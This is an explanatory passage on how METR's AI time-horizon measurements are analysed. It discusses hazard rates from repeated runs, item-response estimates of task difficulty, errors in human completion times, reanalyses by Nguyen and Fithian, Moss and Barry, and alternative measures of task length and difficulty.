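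No model in either release had an interval entirely above one in any of the analyses Zhao counts as evidence. The repeated runs therefore don't support the claim that hazards decline within tasks. But many of the intervals include one, so they don't rule out a mild decline. The analyses also reuse the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

A separate analysis of the same data also suggests that the hazard is not constant. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one success. Under a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter.

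### What the test assumes

The weakest assumption is that runs of the same task are independent. If two runs start together and the same server fault stops both, their outcomes match for a reason unrelated to the task. The extra agreement moves the curves closer together and makes the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs that started in separate batches, at least an hour apart. This removes the effect of faults confined to one batch, but not of causes that several batches share.

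He also estimated how much more often runs in the same batch agreed, and found no clear excess. The check would probably have missed a modest excess, since in simulations it detected an extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. But a small correlation would not overturn the result for the first release, because moving a leading model's estimate to one would take a residual correlation of 0.57 to 0.77.

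The test also assumes that hidden difficulty varies in the same way among short and long tasks. This is doubtful for METR's suite, in which the tasks of up to 30 seconds are single actions and the longer ones are small projects. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the two groups. Leaving out the shortest tasks didn't change Zhao's counts for the leading models, which suggests that the jump doesn't explain those counts. But the kind of task could still change gradually between ten minutes and ten hours. In two of Zhao's artificial examples, a changing mix of tasks moved the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 0.5 to 0.70 and 0.32, respectively.

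METR's choice of which tasks to run again must also not have depended on both their difficulty and their length, and the curve of single successes must really be log-logistic. Noise in the human times probably makes a rising hazard harder to detect, at least if the noise is random measurement error.

Finally, any statement about the hazard *within* a task needs what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a task that takes a human one hour is equivalent to the first hour of a longer task. METR's data can't test this, because they never include the same task at two lengths. The assumption may not hold, because the first hour of an eight-hour project may go into reading code and setting up tools, whereas a one-hour task includes its own difficult finish.

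### Two explanations for the same result

Without the prefix assumption, a small distance between the curves has two possible explanations. One is that the risk of failure rises as an agent works through a task, for instance because its errors build up. The other is that longer tasks are harder for agents per minute of human time, starting from the first minute.

An example with *k* = 2 shows why METR's data can't separate them. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. In the first case, the hazard within a task grows in proportion to the human time covered so far. In the second, the hazard is constant within each task, but tasks that are twice as long have twice the hazard per minute. Either way, the total hazard of a two-hour task is four times that of a one-hour task, so the agent completes 6.25% (0.5^4) of two-hour tasks. The two cases predict the same rates of single and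 double successes at every length. The agent becomes more likely to fail as a run proceeds only in the first case.

The second explanation is at least as plausible as the first, and it does not require the agent to change during the run. Tasks designed to take a professional eight hours usually contain harder problems than ten-minute tasks, rather than more problems of the same kind. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

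### How to read a time-horizon curve

A horizon of two hours means an agent completes about half of the two-hour tasks in a particular collection. It doesn't mean the agent works for two hours before failing, or that it has an even chance on each two-hour task. Finding out whether retrying would help requires repeated runs of each task, because retrying is useful when the results are mixed but nearly useless when the agent never succeeds.

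Time horizons at high reliability should be measured directly, because extrapolating from the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon can give answers that differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on the curve used. Squaring a success rate to predict performance on tasks twice as long is also unreliable, since it assumes that the hazard rate is constant, that tasks don't differ from one another, and that long tasks simply continue short ones.

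The position of the curve is also somewhat uncertain. METR (2026) reported in a March research note that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved most of the tasks. Correcting one mistake in the fit had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The trend over time is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

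The curve isn't evidence that a growing context degrades an agent. Its axis doesn't measure context length, and its long tasks differ from its short ones in the number of steps, the difficulty of the steps and the amount of text all at once. Fitting a different formula doesn't help. The hazard could fall across tasks even if long contexts do serious harm, and it could rise without any such harm because longer tasks may be harder per minute. A model with a longer horizon also isn't necessarily better at handling long contexts, since it may just make fewer mistakes on hard steps.

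Telling these possibilities apart requires nested versions of one task. A tester could take a two-hour task, define a checkpoint that a person reaches after one hour, and write an automatic test for the work at that point. The agent would then attempt only the first half in some runs and the whole task in others, with many runs of each. In the example above, the agent would reach the checkpoint in 50% of runs if the hazard rises within the task, but in only 25% if the hazard is high and constant. Zhao recommends experiments of this kind, and adds that testers could insert errors at chosen points to measure self-conditioning and recovery.

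Even a clear rise in hazard within one task would not reveal its cause, since the second hour may contain harder work. Suppose the agent reaches the checkpoint in 50% of runs and completes the whole task in 6.25%. If it must reach the checkpoint to finish, it completes the second half in 12.5% of the runs that get that far. The tester could start a fresh agent at the checkpoint, with correct files and an exact note. If the fresh agent also finishes 12.5% of the time, the second half is simply hard. If it finishes 50% of the time, something in the first agent's history or files was holding it back, and starting another fresh agent with a padded note would show how much of that was due to length.

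## Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty

The horizontal axis of a horizon curve measures how long people take to complete a task. A task can take a long time because it has many easy steps or because it depends on one hard idea. METR's curve does not distinguish between these two kinds of task, but they fill an agent's context very differently.

Suppose two tasks each take a skilled person four hours. In the first, the person updates 80 configuration files at about three minutes each, and each file refers to names chosen in earlier ones. In the second, the person debugs a 200-line program that occasionally loses a record. They spend nearly all of the time working out that two processes can write to the same place at once, and the fix is one line.

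An agent that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 for each of the 80 files in the first task will have about 144,000 tokens in its context by the end. The second task may need only 10,000. If the agent gets each file right 99.5% of the time, it has a 67% chance of completing the first task (0.995^80). Suppose it also has a 67% chance of finding the flaw in the second. Both tasks then lie at the same point on a plot of success against human time. If the growing context doubled the error rate per file to 1%, success on the first task would fall to 45%, while success on the second would stay at 67%. Human time also doesn't determine how much work the agent does, since an agent might update all 80 files with one short script.

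The time a task takes people does not always match how hard it is for AI systems. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites OSWorld, a set of simple tasks on a computer's graphical interface. People took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, whereas the best AI systems of the time managed a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

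Two simple theories of long tasks correspond to the two four-hour examples. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* divides a task into *n* steps, all of them necessary. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats a long task as only as hard as its hardest subtask. It draws n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the model from the same distribution, and the model succeeds if its largest number exceeds the task's largest. Each number is equally likely to be the largest overall, so

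success = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to human time, this is METR's logistic curve with β = 1. If each minute of human time adds one number to the task, a model with 120 numbers has a two-hour horizon. The theory produces this curve without any compounding or effect of context. Success falls only because longer tasks are more likely to contain something too hard for the model.

### Estimating difficulty from which models succeed

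Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, can measure difficulty without using human time. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered which questions correctly. When AI models take the place of students and tasks the place of questions, the basic formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · (ability − difficulty)

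Here *p* is the model's chance of completing the task, and *a*, the task's discrimination, sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When *a* = 1, a model succeeds 50% of the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every task the same *a*. The zero point of the ability and difficulty scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every model's ability and every task's difficulty doesn't change any prediction.

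An analyst can then compare the estimated difficulties with human time:

difficulty = f(log human time) + the task's own deviation

METR's logistic curve in effect assumes that *f* is a straight line and leaves out the deviation. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated difficulty across several benchmarks and found that it rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, which supports the straight line. The paper then used the line to infer human times for new benchmarks from the models' results alone. These inferred times may be useful for forecasting, but they can't be used to test whether human time predicts difficulty, because the inference assumes that it does.

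### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, letting the data determine the shape of *f*. People had typically made about four attempts at each task, but for 29% of the tasks, or about 66, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve that could never slope downwards and was the same for all AI models. Their main statistical model also let tasks that took people equally long differ in difficulty, and allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated runs.

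Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to linear in the logarithm of human time outside that range. In repeated tests that each held out a fifth of the 79 task families, the flexible curve predicted the held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two fits nearly coincided.

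In the flat region, a large increase in time horizon can reflect only a small improvement in success rate. Suppose, in an invented example with *a* = 1, that difficulty rises by 0.3 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 units between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Increasing a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 to 30 minutes, would then raise its success on 30-minute tasks from 43% to 50%. A further tenfold increase, to 5 hours, would raise its success on 5-hour tasks from 12% to 50%, yet METR's chart shows both increases as the same distance.

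In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that benchmark scores can rank models but don't show how much better one model is than another. Nguyen and Fithian are less pessimistic, since their method estimates how the scale stretches. They found that their estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of relative ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

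Within the flat region, tasks that took people up to 15 times as long were hardly more difficult for AI. This doesn't establish that extra steps and text do little harm, because the shorter tasks in that region may contain harder steps, and human completion time doesn't measure how many tokens an agent used.

Repeated runs show how much of a task's difficulty for a model is not captured by human completion time. If a model's chance of success depended only on human time and its runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a given task would have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases. They did in 83%. Most of this excess probably comes from differences between tasks that take humans the same time, some of which a model nearly always solves and others almost never. Correlation between runs could also contribute. Zhao's repeated-run test relies on the same agreement between runs.

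### How much tasks of equal human time differ

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the size of these differences. He fitted a version of the formula above in which each task has its own discrimination and its own deviation from the difficulty predicted from its human time. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was about 23. A 10-minute task could therefore be as hard as a typical 47-minute task, or occasionally one of nearly four hours.

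Moss argued that this variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. He defined a model's "typical" horizon as the length at which it solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, and its "marginal" horizon as the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of solving a one-hour task of average difficulty, while half of all one-hour tasks are 1.5 units harder than average on a log-odds scale and half are 1.5 units easier. It would solve 47% of the harder tasks and 95% of the easier ones, or 71% overall, so its typical horizon would be an hour but its marginal horizon would be shorter. At 50% success, the gains on easier tasks cancel the losses on harder ones, so the two horizons are equal.

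For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes. The marginal horizon is more useful for deciding whether to give a model an unfamiliar task.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is already closer to the marginal definition because it fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, including the unusually hard ones. Moss agreed that he had been wrong to call METR's figure typical but still doubted that it matched either definition. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also calculated marginal horizons, and his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the difference arose because Moss had combined measured human times with rougher estimates, making errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured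 times.

Barry's March 2026 research note for METR also makes a tenfold overstatement unlikely. One of his methods averages success over tasks of similar length, without assuming a particular curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, his figures imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes by that method and 70 minutes by METR's usual curve, before any correction for errors in human time. Moss's evidence that tasks of equal length differ greatly doesn't depend on the tenfold claim, although errors in the recorded times account for some of the spread.

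### Errors in the human times

Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the experts' estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task that an expert estimated at four hours could therefore take one hour or sixteen. The longest listed times are probably too long on average, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

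To estimate how errors in the human times affect the horizons, Barry added more random errors, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to data without errors. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding errors about as large as those already present sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

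The horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The original curve had been shallow because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a shallow curve reaches 50% later. A slope that looks like a gradual loss of ability on long tasks can therefore depend partly on failures in tasks that take a few seconds or minutes.

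Barry found that the choice of tasks mattered even more than the analysis. When he left out the tasks that METR had published, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a few public optimization tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry called human completion time "a very imperfect proxy" for a task's difficulty for a model.

In January, METR (2026) published a statement of limitations by Kwa that makes several similar points. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he didn't know whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The human times also depend on whom METR hires, since top engineers would finish sooner. METR excludes failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler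 found that accounting for those attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, so excluding them biases the horizons in the opposite direction from overestimating the longest tasks.

METR still stands by the long-run trend. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even sizable errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time. Kwa acknowledges one exception raised by his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times, and a consistent error in those estimates could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025.

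### Where human time or length predicts success poorly

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Vincent Cheng tested the method on other benchmarks. They considered a time horizon meaningless if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own tasks, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average.

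Questions about videos didn't meet this standard. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. To test whether irrelevant footage obscured a stronger relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which parts of a video each question requires. The success rate changed by −0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +0.3. Kwa and Cheng suspect that longer videos don't require more reasoning steps, because a question about an hour of film may still require only two or three observations.

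That explanation fits the idea that success depends more on the number of steps than on the amount of material. But the videos are weak evidence about human time, since a person can skip through a long video. They are also weak evidence about context length, since software may give a model the same number of frames from a long video as from a short one.

On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with what a job paid, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer. Kwa wrote six months later that he still didn't know why. By contrast, estimated human time strongly predicted success on the programming contest questions in LiveCodeBench. Kwa and Cheng think this is because the hard questions are not only longer but also harder in other ways. Human time can therefore predict success well because it correlates with difficulty,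 even if length itself has little effect.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader range of work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. In mid-2024, models succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%. Nguyen and Fithian cite the study as evidence that human time predicts success poorly across the economy. They put GPT-4's horizon on METR's software tasks at about four minutes. The two standards of success differ, because workers judged the answers to the occupational tasks and automatic tests scored the software tasks, but tasks that take people an hour and a half clearly aren't all equally difficult for models.

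METR has since broadened its own measurements. Its Time Horizon 1.1 series ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the reanalyses described here use data from that series or its predecessor. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes one appendix on estimating difficulty and another on diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America, they also added more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation may take a person as long as writing a program, so measuring difficulty only by human completion time would hide this difference.

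### Other measures of length and difficulty

Separating length from difficulty requires measures that can vary independently. The table lists four such measures alongside human time for the configuration files and the lost record, using the invented figures from the start of this section.

| Measure | 80 configuration files | Lost record | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 4 hours | 4 hours | Timed attempts by skilled people |
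| Estimated difficulty | Equal for this agent | Equal for this agent | Results of many models on many tasks |
| Dependent steps | 80 | 1 | A solution divided at points that a test can check |
| Minimum reading | 120,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | The smallest set of text that is enough to solve the task |
| Chance of failing a step posed alone | 0.5% | 33% | The correct state before each step, and many short runs |

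Estimated difficulty from item-response theory is the easiest to obtain, because developers already have the results. It predicts success better than human time does, but it can't separate the causes of failure. If a long context makes models fail a task, the method rates the task as more difficult. An analyst who adjusted for this difficulty would remove part of the effect of context length. Estimated difficulty is more useful as the outcome to explain, with the other measures as possible causes.

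*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* takes a similar approach. It had GPT-5.4 rate METR's longer tasks on about 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether a task resembles common training material or has a score that an agent can check easily. It then compared these ratings with how much models' success differed from what human completion time predicted. Analysts could add the number of steps and the amount of required reading to a list of features like this.

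Counting dependent steps requires a reference solution and a record of which results each step uses. Restoration depth in ProgramDistill is one such count. The main weakness is that an agent may solve the task another way, as with the script that updates all 80 files at once, so the analyst should check the count against successful runs by several agents.

To find the minimum reading a task requires, a tester can start with the files a successful run used, remove them one at a time, and see whether agents can still solve the task. The result is a lower limit on what the agent must read. The agent's actual context also includes wrong turns and repeated output. The minimum is therefore better for comparing tasks, because it doesn't increase when a struggling agent reads more.

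Measuring the difficulty of steps posed alone comes closest to isolating the effect of length, but it takes many runs. Estimating an error rate of 0.5% to within about 0.1 percentage points (one standard error) takes roughly 5,000 short runs. For the configuration files, the tester could spread these over the 80 steps, at about 62 runs each, to estimate only the average error rate. A hundred runs would estimate the 67% success rate on the lost record to within about 5 points. The tester must repeat the measurement for each model, because a step's difficulty can vary between models.

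Even with all four measures, a collection of tasks is of little use if its long tasks always have more steps, more reading and harder steps. It should also include tasks with many easy steps and little reading, such as a long series of small edits to one short file, and tasks with one easy step and a lot of reading, such as finding the one clause that two long contracts don't share.
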